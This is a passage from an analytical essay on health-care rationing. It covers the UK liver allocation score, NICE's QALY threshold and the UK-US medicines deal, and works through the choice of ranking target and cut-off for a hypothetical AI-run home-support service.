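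Menon's point is true of any fixed supply of organs, and it applies equally to the original choice of five years. McGowan's defense is stronger, but it supports a different aim from the official one. If the aim is to prevent deaths on the list, a score that mostly measures urgency is reasonable, and NHS Blood and Transplant could call it an urgency score. Critics could then argue directly about whether to prioritize urgency. The transplant surgeon Nigel Heaton, for example, told the BBC that young patients in no immediate danger may deteriorate until a transplant is less likely to succeed.

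The evidence that the scheme saves lives is fairly good but does not settle the choice of target. Narayanan and colleagues accept that follow-up studies found fewer deaths than under the old system. They suspect this is because the score is better at identifying urgent cases, or because sharing livers nationally helped patients in regions that had done badly. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, reports more mixed results. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, the figure has ranged from 6% to 12%, and the pandemic disrupted part of that period.

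Two revisions left the five-year limit in place. In October 2022 NHS Blood and Transplant updated the estimates behind the score, partly to correct a fault that had disadvantaged cancer patients, and in May 2023 it stopped considering whether a patient was in hospital. A wider official review followed, and in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient organizations asked the reviewers to consider benefits beyond five years and quality of life on the waiting list. PSC Support is a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease that doctors often diagnose in people's twenties or thirties.

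Besides extending the limit, the reviewers recommended a score based on need, with measures of quality of life and clinical factors beyond the standard severity score, according to PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to their draft report. They also advised against using age as an unadjusted variable. The charity agreed with them that nobody yet has a well-tested way to measure quality of life for this purpose. Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that work would move to implementation, but gave no start date for a new score.

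NHS Blood and Transplant has since changed the priority of young heart patients more directly. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reported on December 2 that children would get much higher priority for suitable adult hearts from the following week. Children had been waiting five times longer than adults, and the old rules put them behind adults whenever the donor was 16 or older. Doctors and families could see what they were objecting to because the old rule stated who came first, as the new one does. The disadvantage to young liver patients took much longer to find because it came from a time limit inside a formula.

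### How a questionnaire changes the ranking

NICE ranks treatments, not people, but its method also depends on choices that few patients hear about. To calculate QALYs, it needs a number for each state of health. It normally gets this from EQ-5D, a questionnaire that covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The older version, EQ-5D-3L, allows three answers to each question, and the newer EQ-5D-5L allows five, which raises the number of possible health states from 243 to 3,125. Researchers use the general public's preferences to build a "value set" that converts each state into a number. Full health is 1, and states that people regard as worse than death fall below zero.

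In *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, Lamb (2026) reported that NICE confirmed its move to the new British value set on August 27, 2026. Researchers had collected the old values in the 1990s. NICE argued that the population, health care and public attitudes had changed since then, and that methods for measuring preferences had improved.

The new values are higher on average and closer together. *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England* (Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo, 2026) explains that higher values increase the QALYs gained by extending life in imperfect health. Closer values reduce the QALYs gained from treatments that only improve health, because those gains depend on the difference between two values.

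One hypothetical treatment costs £28,000 and improves a patient's health for five years. Another costs £50,400 and gives a patient two more years of life. NICE's threshold is £25,000 to £35,000 per quality-adjusted life year (QALY).

| | Old values | New values |
|---|---|---|
| **Improves health for five years** | from 0.50 to 0.70 | from 0.64 to 0.765 |
| QALYs gained | 5 × 0.20 = 1.0 | 5 × 0.125 = 0.625 |
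| Cost per QALY | £28,000 | £44,800 |
| **Adds two years of life** | each year worth 0.70 | each year worth 0.765 |
| QALYs gained | 2 × 0.70 = 1.4 | 2 × 0.765 = 1.53 |
| Cost per QALY | £36,000 | about £32,900 |

The first treatment meets the cost test under the old values, and the second just misses it. Switching to the new values reverses these results, even though the treatments' effectiveness, their costs and the threshold have not changed.

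The cost-effectiveness of real treatments shifts in the same directions. Biz and colleagues recalculated the cost per QALY for 39 past NICE decisions. It fell by a median of 12% for cancer drugs and rose by a median of 59% for drugs that treated other conditions, such as migraine, ulcerative colitis, eczema and psoriasis, without extending life. Results were mixed for drugs that extended the lives of people with other conditions.

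NICE warned that the 59% figure was based on only 11 results. Most of those treatments brought very small gains in QALYs, so a modest price cut could offset much of the change, and NICE did not expect patients to lose much access. Lamb, writing for the drug industry's British trade association, was less confident. The association's study of 71 appraisals found that patients could lose access to some medicines or have their access restricted. Drug companies have an interest in avoiding price cuts, but they agree with NICE about which treatments the change favors.

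Better measurement still requires a value judgment, because researchers have to decide what to ask the public. To build a value set, they ask people to imagine their own health. *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, from the health economics research organization OHE, notes that people may answer differently when asked how the health service should share its money. When that question is about care at the end of life, many prefer improving patients' quality of life to extending their lives. The new values tend to favor extending life over improving its quality. Neither answer is mistaken, so someone has to decide which question should guide a public budget. NICE's separate weights for severe illness correct for some of this difference, but they are another value judgment.

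### People and facts that the score leaves out

Models learn from records of what happened to people, and what happened depended partly on how institutions treated them. Narayanan and colleagues describe a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to develop complications than other pneumonia patients. This was true in the data because hospitals had sent the patients with asthma to intensive care. A hospital that sent such patients home based on the prediction would have taken away the treatment that protected them. Researchers noticed the problem before anyone used the model.

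The liver score had a comparable fault that nobody noticed until after its launch. Changing only a patient's diagnosis, from no cancer to cancer, raised their predicted survival on the waiting list. As a result, patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score in its first three years. The developers had built separate models for people with and without cancer, using separate sources of data. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the cancer patients in those data may have been younger or healthier in other ways. Each model could look sensible to an expert who read it alone, and the fault appeared only when researchers ran the same patients through both. Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* that patients and clinicians should be able to understand how such an algorithm reaches its results. Ian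 Rowe now co-leads the scheme's redesign.

Some people do not appear in the data. The studies of the new EQ-5D values left out NICE's program for very rare diseases, partly because most of these diseases begin in childhood and the questionnaire is for adults. NICE also did not assess the effect on family carers, since only 25 of its published appraisals, or 4%, had counted carers' quality of life. Similarly, the home-support agent can rank the 400 people who were referred, but it has no information about people who needed support and had nobody to refer them.

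A score can also omit facts about the people it does include. The liver score counts days alive, so a day in misery on the waiting list counts as much as a day in good health. One patient in PSC Support's joint response waited more than three years and was too ill to work by the second year. Another had an itch so severe that sleep was almost impossible. None of the five EQ-5D questions is directly about itching either, though a patient could report it as discomfort. Morgan and Brown suspect in *A new value set, an old question* that the conditions most disadvantaged by the new values are often ones that EQ-5D measures poorly. Both work for the drug company GSK, which sells medicines that NICE assesses, but the idea is plausible and other researchers could test it.

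Adding every omitted fact would not make a score fair. Quality-of-life measures can disadvantage disabled people, because a year of life with a disability may count as less than a full QALY. Trivedi and Heaton both stressed that young liver patients were often born with their disease or developed it early, while some older patients had damaged their livers by drinking. Many people think that difference should matter, but many others don't want the health service to judge how patients live. Narayanan and colleagues observe that no committee would want to decide how much to penalize drinking. They worry that a formula lets committees avoid such arguments by counting only what is easy to calculate. A committee may well be right to leave a fact out, but it should be able to show that it considered including it.

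### Ranking the same people in several ways

An operator can make these judgments visible by ranking the same people under several targets. In the home-support service, a panel would first list the possible targets. It should do this before anyone sees the results, or its members may choose whichever target favors the people they already had in mind. Each target needs to specify whose benefit counts, over what period and in what unit. If an agent is told only to help "those who would benefit most," its language model makes these choices, influenced by its own values.

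The panel can then apply the candidate criteria to the woman who can barely leave her bed and the man in moderate health, who are competing for the last place. Suppose the woman's daughter looks after her and would also benefit from the help. Much of the woman's own gain would come at once, while the man's would come later, mainly from a lower risk of falling. She misses hospital appointments because she cannot travel, so her predicted hospital costs are low.

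| Candidate target | Woman | Man | Who gets the place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own gain over a year | 0.12 QALY | 0.16 QALY | Man |
| Own gain over three months | 0.05 QALY | 0.02 QALY | Woman |
| Own gain plus carer's gain over a year | 0.18 QALY | 0.16 QALY | Woman |
| Current health, worst first | 0.30 | 0.65 | Woman |
| Predicted hospital costs, highest first | £3,000 | £5,000 | Man |

The woman ranks higher under three of the five targets, but that is not a reason to choose her, because the panel could have listed more targets that favor either person. The table is useful because it shows what the panel would have to believe to choose each person. To choose the man based on hospital cost, for example, the panel would have to treat the woman's missed appointments as a sign that she needs less help, the mistake that Obermeyer and colleagues found.

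Next, the service would rank all 400 people under each target and compare the top 100 from each ranking. Suppose 70 people would get a place whether the agent ranked by own gain over a year or by current health. The choice between those two targets then decides the outcome for 60 people, 30 who would get a place only under the first and 30 only under the second. The panel needs to know who these 60 are, including their ages, ethnic groups and disabilities and whether they live alone. With this information, the panel could also carry out the duty Heinrichs proposed, to measure how criteria affect different groups. A few anonymous case descriptions would also help, since percentages alone can make a hard choice look easy.

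The developers of the liver score simulated who would have received livers if the scheme had ranked patients by survival on the list, by survival after transplant, or by the difference between them, as Allen and colleagues describe. They could also have compared counting survival over five years with counting it over a longer period. That would have required rough assumptions about later survival, but it could have shown how much young patients stood to lose, a concern their representatives had already raised.

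Comparing targets will not reveal an error that affects all of them. If the referral letters understate the needs of people who speak little English, those people will rank too low whichever target is used. The panel therefore needs evidence from outside the system. Obermeyer and colleagues could detect the bias because they had medical records that showed how ill patients were, regardless of how much their care cost. The home-support service could send assessors to visit a random sample of applicants, including some whom the agent turned down, and compare their findings with the agent's estimates.

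All this takes time, and delay can also harm people. Narayanan and colleagues note that public participation improved an American system for matching kidneys, but that the process took ten years, during which a much worse system stayed in use. The home-support panel could set itself a deadline of, say, three months and use a provisional target until then.

Finally, the panel would record its choice, the alternatives it rejected and its reasons. It might decide to rank people by their own gain plus their carer's gain over a year. It could then explain that three months was too short to count the prevention of falls, that hospital costs partly reflect access to hospitals, and that ranking by current health alone could give places to people whom the service can't help. It should also admit the main objection, that an applicant with no family has no carer whose gain can count. The man would lose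 his place under this target. If he asked why, the service could tell him that he would have had a place if the panel had counted only the applicants' own gains, and that the panel knew this when it decided to include carers.

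## Setting the cut-off

After choosing what to rank people by, an operator has to choose how far down the ranking to go. The home-support service stops at the 100th person because it has 100 places a month. Capacity is one of four common grounds for a cut-off. An operator can also stop when the next place would do less good than the same money would do elsewhere (the opportunity cost), or when it would cost more than society is willing to pay for the benefit. Or it can follow precedent and keep the cut-off from earlier decisions.

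### Capacity

A transplant center with ten livers cannot treat an eleventh patient, however valuable the treatment would be. Home-support places are different because somebody decided to buy 100 of them. The operator can truthfully tell the 101st applicant that no places are left, but the applicant can then ask why there were only 100, and the operator cannot answer that by citing capacity.

Cut-offs set by capacity also move with demand. Suppose a cold January brings 500 referrals, and the last person admitted gains 0.19 QALY. Someone who would gain 0.17 gets nothing, though they would have had a place in December. A fixed percentile has a related fault, because it selects the same share of patients however ill they are that year. The American hospital whose software used cost as a proxy for need put forward everyone above the 97th percentile of scores, which is 3% of patients in any year.

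Having room for 100 people doesn't justify filling every place. The agent keeps admitting people until it reaches 100, even if the last 20 would hardly benefit. The money spent on those 20 places might do more for other patients' health, and the operator can only find out by estimating what else that money could do.

### Net health benefit

Health economists compare the two uses of the money with a measure called net health benefit:

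Net health benefit = QALYs gained − (cost ÷ k)

Here k is the cost of producing one QALY elsewhere, so cost ÷ k is the number of QALYs that other people lose. The service originally ranked applicants by their own gain over a year. Under that ranking, the last person admitted gains 0.16 QALY from a place that costs £4,000. Whether that is a good use of the money depends on k.

| k | QALYs that £4,000 would produce elsewhere | Net health benefit of the last place |
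|---|---|---|
| £15,000 | 0.27 | about −0.11 |
| £25,000 | 0.16 | 0 |
| £35,000 | 0.11 | about +0.05 |

The middle column also gives the cut-off based on opportunity cost, because a place improves health overall only if the applicant gains more than other people lose. At £15,000, applicants would need to gain at least 0.27 QALY, or about 97 days of full health, and the service should leave some places empty. At £35,000, they would need to gain only 0.11 QALY, or about 42 days, and there may be a case for more than 100 places.

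Suppose 40 of the 100 people admitted fall below the stricter cut-off and would gain an average of 0.2 QALYs each. Turning them away would deprive them of 8 QALYs and free £160,000 a month. That money would bring other patients about 10.7 QALYs if k is £15,000, but only 6.4 if k is £25,000, in which case the refusals would do more harm than good.

All this assumes that the money reaches other patients. If the £160,000 went back to a finance department and improved no one's health, 40 people would have lost their support for no benefit. An operator who relies on opportunity cost should therefore be able to say where the savings go.

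The operator also needs a k that fits its budget and its target. If a local council pays for the places out of its social care budget, other users of social care lose out, and an estimate of k based on hospitals and GPs may be badly wrong. If the panel counts carers' gains when it ranks applicants, it also needs to count the losses of carers elsewhere. The formula gives every QALY the same weight, so no value of k can settle whether a QALY should count for more when it goes to someone who is very ill, or resolve the dispute about adding up small benefits.

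### Evidence on the cost of a QALY

NICE's manual says the NICE threshold should reflect opportunity cost. But the original range of £20,000 to £30,000 came from deliberation and judgment, partly because nobody had the evidence when NICE began (Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues, 2026, *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative*).

Claxton, Martin and colleagues (2015) made the best-known attempt to supply that evidence in *Methods for the estimation of the NICE cost-effectiveness threshold*. They compared what local NHS bodies spent on different groups of diseases with how many people died of them. They then estimated how a small change in the whole NHS budget would spread across 23 categories of spending, and converted the effects into QALYs. Their central estimate, based on spending in 2008 and deaths between 2008 and 2010, was £12,936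 per QALY, usually rounded to £13,000.

Such comparisons are difficult because the NHS gives more money to areas where people are sicker. Martin, Claxton and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of different types of NHS expenditure on health*, found that, before they adjusted for need, areas that spent more had higher death rates. They got around this by using the gap between each area's actual budget and the target set by the government's funding formula. The government moves budgets toward their targets over several years, so some areas receive more than their target and others less. Once researchers have adjusted for local need, those gaps should have little to do with how ill people are. If death rates still vary with the gaps, spending is the likely cause.

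Martin and colleagues used this and similar features of the formula, with data for 2016/17, to estimate the cost of a QALY. They put it at about £8,000 for locally commissioned services, on their most cautious results, and at £6,000 to £7,000 for the NHS as a whole. Estimates from earlier studies, which used data from 2003 to 2012, ranged from about £6,000 to £10,000.

The studies' close agreement, which impresses Vallejo-Torres and colleagues, is weaker evidence than it looks because the studies have several authors in common and rely on the same large assumption. Nobody has data on quality of life by disease for each local area, so the researchers assume that spending reduces the whole burden of a disease in line with its effect on deaths, and they extend the result to conditions that rarely kill people. Almost half of NHS spending goes on disease areas with very few deaths. If an extra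 pound does less good there than for heart disease, the true k is higher than the estimates.

The Office of Health Economics (OHE, 2015) made a similar complaint when the first study came out, arguing that a serious shortage of data had forced the researchers to rely on many strong assumptions. The OHE receives money from the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI), but it also employed one of the study's authors, as Claxton and colleagues disclosed. *Is investing in medicines harming the health of the UK population?*, which Jordan wrote for the ABPI, cites later work by Zamora and Towse, who found several plausible sets of assumptions that would put the estimate within NICE's old range.

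*Beyond the Margin* (Rand, 2026) raises a newer challenge, that researchers may be measuring the wrong cost. Rand divided England's health spending by the QALYs the health sector might have added since 1948, and got an average of £30,300 to £44,150 per QALY. Rand argues that if managers cut services indiscriminately when money is short, the loss will be closer to this average than to the estimates for small changes in spending. But the estimates for small changes come from what happened when real local budgets were larger or smaller, so they already include whatever poor choices managers made. Rand also had to assume that health services caused 40% to 60% of the rise in longevity, and the result depends heavily on that share.

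The Department of Health and Social Care uses £15,000 per QALY in its impact assessments. Jordan notes that this figure is in 2016 prices and would be £19,085 in late-2024 prices. On current evidence, a k between £10,000 and £20,000 is easier to defend than £25,000 or more, though the higher figures remain possible. If the home-support service draws on NHS money, its last few places probably deprive other patients of more health than they provide.

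### Two decades of new drugs

In *Population-health impact of new drugs*, Naci, Murphy and colleagues (2024) used the £15,000 figure to judge NICE's record. They took 183 new drugs that NICE recommended between 2000 and 2020, estimated from sales data how many patients had received each one, and multiplied that number by the QALYs and costs per patient in NICE's appraisals. About 19.8 million patients gained 3.75 million QALYs, at an extra cost of £75.1 billion. At £15,000 per QALY, the same money would have produced 5 million QALYs in existing services, so patients as a whole lost about 1.25 million QALYs.

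The losses were concentrated in particular kinds of drug. Cancer drugs accounted for a net loss of 0.87 million QALYs, while drugs for infections brought a net gain. In 2010, for instance, NICE accepted trastuzumab for one kind of stomach cancer at £43,206 per QALY, which meant that others lost 2.88 QALYs for every one those patients gained.

The total depends heavily on k. Dividing £75.1 billion by 3.75 million gives an average cost of about £20,000 per QALY, so the drugs did net good only if k was above that. Naci and colleagues found a net gain when they set k at £30,000. Using Jordan's £19,085 would still give a small loss of about 0.2 million QALYs, and using the £8,000 estimate from Martin and colleagues would make the loss more than four times the published one.

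The study may undercount the drugs' benefits because it stops in 2020. Only 35 of the 183 drugs had cheaper generic or similar versions by then, and patients will keep benefiting from the others after those drugs' prices fall. The researchers tested large price cuts for the 35, but the total stayed negative. The study could also overcount some benefits, since NICE assesses many cancer drugs before anyone has shown that they prolong life.

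### The UK-US medicines deal

In December 2025 the British government agreed to spend more on new medicines in return for tariff-free exports of medicines and medical devices to the United States. The rise in NICE's threshold was part of the deal. *Health costs of the UK-US trade deal on pharmaceuticals* (Cross, Claxton and Hill, 2026), published in the medical journal BMJ, estimated that the deal would lead to 229,000 excess deaths in England by 2036.

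They assumed that the government would keep its promise to raise spending on new medicines from 0.3% of national income to 0.6% by 2036, and that the economy would grow by 1.5% a year. The extra cost to the English NHS would then rise from £1.3 billion in 2028 to £8.8 billion in 2036, and total £44.7 billion. They also assumed that the NHS would get no extra money for this and would have to cut other care, and that each pound cut would cause as many deaths as past research on NHS spending implies. When they added the effects on adult social care, their estimate rose to 291,000 deaths. BMJ Group (2026), the journal's publisher, labeled the article "Analysis, opinion" and said that outside reviewers had checked it.

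Other published figures draw on the same line of research. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Inside the £64bn pharma deal that could cost more lives than Covid* (2026) reports an earlier estimate by Claxton's team for the whole United Kingdom, and Vallejo-Torres and colleagues quote an estimate per £1 billion of extra annual spending. Converting them to the same units shows how closely they agree.

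| Published figures | Deaths per £1 billion | Cost per death |
|---|---|---|
| Cross and colleagues, NHS only: 229,000 deaths, £44.7 billion | 5,120 | £195,000 |
| Cross and colleagues, with social care: 291,000 deaths, £44.7 billion | 6,510 | £154,000 |
| Cross and colleagues, stated cost of averting a death | 6,540 | £153,000 |
| The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, whole UK: 330,000 deaths, nearly £64 billion | about 5,160 | about £194,000 |
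| Vallejo-Torres and colleagues: 4,500 deaths for £1 billion | 4,500 | £222,000 |

The highest rate is about 45% above the lowest. Cross and colleagues state a cost of £153,000 per death averted by existing health services. But that figure matches their total that includes social care, and their headline estimate implies about £195,000. They do not explain the difference.

The QALY figures are further apart. Vallejo-Torres and colleagues report that £1 billion of displaced spending would lose nearly 120,000 QALYs, which implies a k of about £8,300. With the health department's £15,000, the loss would be about 67,000. Quoting the 120,000 alongside the £15,000 therefore mixes two values of k. These discrepancies don't change the direction of the estimate, but "roughly 200,000 to 300,000" would be more honest than 229,000.

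A more serious objection is that the estimate leaves out any health gains from the new medicines. *Will the UK–US pharmaceuticals deal really cause 229,000 excess deaths?* (2026), a reply to the BMJ article, calls this a "maximally pessimistic" approach. Cross and colleagues had argued that the gains would be small because NICE already approves more than 90% of the medicines it assesses and expects the higher threshold to add only two to five a year. Most of the money would therefore pay higher prices for drugs that patients would have received anyway. The reply points out that the approval rate omits drugs that companies never submit or submit late.

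Some patients have clearly gained. In September 2026 NICE cleared the cancer drug Enhertu for a further type of breast cancer after a two-year delay, and pharmaphorum's *MPs seek probe into UK-US pharma deal's impact on NHS* linked the decision to the new threshold. In the same article, Sally Gainsbury of the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, said that spending on new branded medicines brings half as much health as spending the same money on existing services. If that held for the whole £44.7 billion, the net loss would be about half the gross loss, or more if much of the money only raised prices.

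Critics also dispute where the money will come from. ABPI's *Time to emphasise the economics in health economics* argues that the funding would not exist without the deal and will not come out of other NHS care. The health department did not recognize the £45 billion figure and said that it had already set money aside, according to the American broadcaster KRDO. Cross and colleagues reply that the NHS must pay from allocations that the government made six months before the deal. That is a good answer for the next few years, because money already allocated to health could have paid for other care. It is weaker for the 2030s, because a future government could raise the NHS budget to cover the cost, and most of the estimated deaths would occur only if it did not.

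The reply to the BMJ article applies the same method to recent pay rises for resident doctors, the hospital doctors who have not yet become consultants. It arrives at about 100,000 to 120,000 deaths by 2036, before counting social care, and presents this as a sign that the method is unsound. That calculation uses a cost of £153,000 per death, and the £195,000 behind the headline estimate would give roughly 77,000 to 92,000 deaths. Pay rises do use money that could have paid for other care, and it isn't absurd to count that loss. The result is absurd because the calculation leaves out what the pay rises achieve, such as keeping doctors in their jobs and ending strikes. The comparison is a good reason to count benefits in both cases.

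Using a single k for such large sums is also a problem. An estimate based on small differences between local budgets may not hold for a change of £8.8 billion a year, because each extra pound might buy less health as spending rises. EEPRU, a British health economics research unit, is studying whether this happens. The home-support service is small enough for this not to matter.

### Willingness to pay

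The Office of Health Economics, which has not focused on the number of deaths, argued in *NICE's new cost-effectiveness threshold* (2026) that the threshold should reflect society's priorities, including aims such as innovation and economic growth, and should change over time. It also asked whether any evidence supported the range of £25,000 to £35,000.

Surveys and government guidance often place a high monetary value on health. The British Treasury's guidance values a QALY at £70,000, according to Jordan. On that valuation, the last home-support place provides £11,200 worth of health for £4,000. This is a strong argument for a larger budget, because the NHS could produce many more QALYs at far below £70,000 each. It doesn't justify spending up to £70,000 per QALY from the existing budget. If k is £15,000, spending £70,000 to gain one QALY would deprive other patients of more than four.

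The ABPI suggests that one threshold can reflect both efficient NHS spending and the government's willingness to pay. That would work if the government kept raising the health budget until another QALY cost what society was willing to pay for it. As long as the two figures are as far apart as £15,000 and £70,000, an operator with a fixed budget has to use the lower one or accept that its decisions will reduce health overall.

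A government may accept losses to other patients for the sake of investment. The reply to Cross and colleagues reports that AstraZeneca announced £300 million of investment in Britain in April 2026, and that its chief executive and the prime minister credited the new pricing. A government can reasonably value such investment, but should count it as a separate benefit and leave k alone, since raising k understates what other patients lose. Most services that ration care with AI have no industrial policy to pursue, and their operators would struggle to tell a refused applicant that economic growth was the reason.

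### Precedent

According to the ABPI, NICE's original threshold approximated what its committees were already accepting in their early years. Precedent of this kind has some value because patients and companies can predict decisions, and two people with the same claim get the same answer in different years. Past use does not show that the number was right, but an operator can reasonably keep an old cut-off while it looks for better evidence.

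Precedents can also drift. Naci and colleagues found that the median cost per QALY of the drugs NICE recommended rose from £21,545 in 2000–2004 to £28,555 in 2015–2020, although the official range never changed. A model that learns from past approvals will copy such drift, and an agent instructed to follow normal practice may do the same, which would leave the operator with a cut-off that nobody chose.

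A fixed threshold becomes harder for a life-extending drug to meet the later the drug is launched, even if its price stays the same. Large and colleagues (2026) explain in *The impact of inflation on incremental costs in HTA* that people who live longer need more health care, and that this care becomes more expensive each year. Vallejo-Torres and colleagues, however, object to raising the threshold in line with inflation, because k depends on what the NHS gives up, and the services it would cut today may not be the ones it would have cut 20 years ago. Both points are sound, and they suggest that an operator should re-estimate k regularly rather than simply freeze it or index it to prices.

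### Cut-offs for predicted risk

Many predictive models estimate the chance that someone is in need, but not how much they would benefit from help. The cut-off is then a probability. To choose it, an operator has to compare the mistake of giving a place to someone who doesn't need it with the mistake of missing someone who does.

Call the harm of a needless place C1 and the harm of missing someone in need C2. If a person has probability p of being in need, giving them a place carries an expected harm of (1 − p) × C1, and refusing them carries an expected harm of p × C2. The place is the better choice when

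(1 − p) × C1 < p × C2

Adding p × C1 to both sides gives C1 < p × (C1 + C2), so the service should help everyone whose probability is above

p* = C1 ÷ (C1 + C2)

If missing someone is four times as bad as a needless place, p* is 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 0.2. Conversely, a cut-off of p* implies that a miss is (1 − p*) ÷ p* times as bad as a needless place, so 0.1 implies nine times as bad and 0.5 implies equally bad. Software commonly uses 0.5 by default, and an operator who leaves it there has made a value judgment, perhaps without noticing. Few people would think an unneeded month of home support is as bad as giving no support to someone who can't get out of bed.

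In the data behind the model, 24% of the people on Los Angeles's list of those at high risk of homelessness became homeless. Helping someone with that average risk is worthwhile if missing a person who would become homeless is more than about three times as bad as helping one who would have kept their home anyway. Many people would accept that ratio. But the harm of a miss, C2, includes only the harm that help would have prevented. If the county's cash and casework kept housed only one in three of the people who would otherwise become homeless, a miss would do only a third as much harm as homelessness, and the cut-off should be higher.

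The formula can also use k. Suppose that a person who needs home support would gain 0.5 QALY from a £4,000 place, and that anyone else would gain nothing. A needless place then takes 4,000 ÷ k QALYs from other patients (C1). Missing someone in need loses 0.5 QALY minus that amount (C2), because the service keeps the £4,000. With k at £25,000, C1 is 0.16 and C2 is 0.34, so p* is 0.32. With k at £15,000, p* is about 0.53, and with k at £35,000 it is about 0.23. A cut-off of 0.5 happens to be nearly right for the lowest of these values of k.

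An operator can use p* only if the model's probabilities are accurate, meaning that about 20 of every 100 people rated at 0.2 turn out to be in need. A score that only ranks people is not enough. If more people are above p* than the service has places for, it has to stop at a higher probability, and it should tell the people above p* whom it turns away that they met the standard for help but there were too few places.

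A low cut-off gives help to more people when a high score qualifies them for it, but turns more people away when a high score is grounds for refusal. In the second case, wrongly flagging someone denies them help they should have had, and missing someone gives them help they should not have had. For example, a doctor who refused pain medication to everyone whose risk of drug misuse NarxCare estimated at above 0.2 would be treating a missed case of misuse as four times as bad as needlessly leaving a patient in pain.

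## Who has the authority to set or move a limit

Health economists can estimate how much a QALY costs elsewhere in the NHS, but they cannot require NICE to use their figure. Until 2026 only NICE's board could change its threshold. The British government has since given that power to ministers, who used it almost at once. The dispute that followed was about both whether ministers had the right to choose the number and whether they chose it well. Anyone who gives an AI system a limit faces the same two questions.

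### How NICE's threshold rose

NICE started work in 1999 without an explicit threshold and adopted the range of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY in 2004, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *NICE cost effectiveness threshold regulations* (2025). NICE's board could move the range only for reasons connected with health and social care, because the law limited its duties to those areas. It could not have raised the threshold to attract investment or win a trade concession. The threshold matters a great deal to patients because the NHS in England must normally fund a treatment within three months of NICE recommending it.

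On December 1, 2025, the government announced that the range for new medicines would rise to £25,000–£35,000 as part of its deal with the United States. Drug companies had paused or withdrawn nearly £2 billion of British investment before the deal, and Health Secretary James Murray (2026) later told Parliament that doing nothing would almost certainly have brought significant American tariffs. According to Parallel Parliament's *Drugs*, the government's promise to spend more on innovative medicines had an interim target of 0.35% of national income by the end of 2028.

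Ministers did not yet have the legal power to change the threshold. Eight days after the announcement, DHSC opened a five-week consultation on proposals to let the health secretary direct NICE on the threshold and to end NICE's duty to consult the public when it changed its methods to follow such a direction. DHSC presented the higher threshold as one example of how ministers might use the power. But NICE (2025) had already said that it would apply the new range as soon as the regulations allowed. On January 30, before the government had responded to the consultation, DSIT (2026), the science department, told a parliamentary committee that the deal committed the government to the change. The consultation did not ask whether the threshold should rise. The government had already promised another country that it would, and people could comment only on the legal means of keeping that promise.

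DHSC's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) reports that 155 of 203 complete responses (76%) opposed dropping the duty to consult, while 29 supported it. The opponents included 60 of the 76 organizations that replied. About half of the organizations that gave their type were businesses, which differed sharply from other respondents on other questions. For example, 89% of businesses wanted the power to cover all NICE guidance on health spending, while 53% of all respondents opposed that. Several respondents wanted ministers to control more of NICE's methods, such as the discount rate, which determines how much less a future benefit counts than a present one. Respondents chose to take part, so the 76% does not measure public opinion, but the responses do show that many organizations with opposing interests wanted to keep the duty.

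The government announced in March 2026 that it would go ahead. The power covers NICE's appraisals of new treatments, including those for very rare diseases, but not its other guidance, and ministers still cannot tell NICE what to recommend about a particular treatment. The new range took effect in April. By mid-July, Murray wrote, NICE had approved nine medicines that it would probably have refused before, including one for a brain tumor that affects children as young as 12. NICE had forecast only three to five extra approvals a year. A backlog may explain part of the difference, because NICE had planned to pause borderline decisions until it could apply the new range. *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say* (Marshall, 2026) reports the longer-term benefit that the drug industry's trade association estimated in November.

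### The unpublished assessment and the court case

The government published an impact assessment of the new power without figures for costs or benefits, because DHSC reasoned that the power would have no effects until ministers used it. When they used it, the government refused to publish the assessment of that decision. In *Prescription Drugs*, a written answer to Parliament, health minister Preet Kaur Gill (2026) said there were no plans to give the assessment or the modeling even to the Health and Social Care Committee, because it contained commercially sensitive information.

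In July, Murray gave the committee a summary that put the cost at about £1 billion in England over the current spending period. It left out the modeling for later years, when Murray expected higher costs. Murray argued that long-range forecasts were too uncertain to give a more reliable picture, even if shared in confidence, and that releasing them would weaken the government in talks with drug companies and the United States. In September, the chairs of six parliamentary committees asked the National Audit Office, which examines public spending, to investigate. pharmaphorum reported that the Nuffield Trust had also launched an appeal to force publication.

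The argument about negotiations is partly sound, because a company that knew how much the government expected to pay would have less reason to accept a lower price. But an estimate of the care that other patients might lose would reveal much less about the government's bargaining position. Uncertainty is a weaker reason for secrecy, since the government could publish a range of forecasts with its assumptions. If outside estimates of lost health leave out the benefits of the new medicines, as Murray complained, the government's own comparison of benefits and losses is even more valuable.

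A House of Lords committee also questioned how ministers had acquired the power. It asked why the government had made the deal as a non-binding memorandum of understanding rather than a treaty, and why ministers had used secondary legislation, pharmacy.biz reported. Ministers make secondary legislation under an existing Act, and it usually gets less scrutiny than a new Act.

Two campaign groups, Just Treatment and Global Justice Now, have taken that last question to court. In May their lawyers threatened to seek a judicial review unless the government revoked the regulations. The groups argue that secondary legislation altered the intent of the primary legislation behind it (Dearden, 2026, *The US pharma deal is a crime against UK healthcare*). Just Treatment's *Resist Trump’s NHS attack* (2026) announced on June 3 that they had filed their claim and were waiting for permission for a full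 review. There appears to be no ruling yet.

A judicial review decides whether ministers acted lawfully. If the groups win, ministers may lose the power, but £25,000 to £35,000 could still be a sensible range, because the evidence for it will be the same whichever side wins.

### The right to decide and the reasons for the decision

The government argues mainly that the threshold is "a matter of public policy" because it affects how much of the health budget goes to new treatments. DHSC says that elected ministers should balance affordability, access to medicines and a flourishing economy, and that NICE had no remit to consider the economy. NICE did not oppose this, and its chief executive, Samantha Roberts, said that in a tax-funded service "it is right that government decides on the level of health spend".

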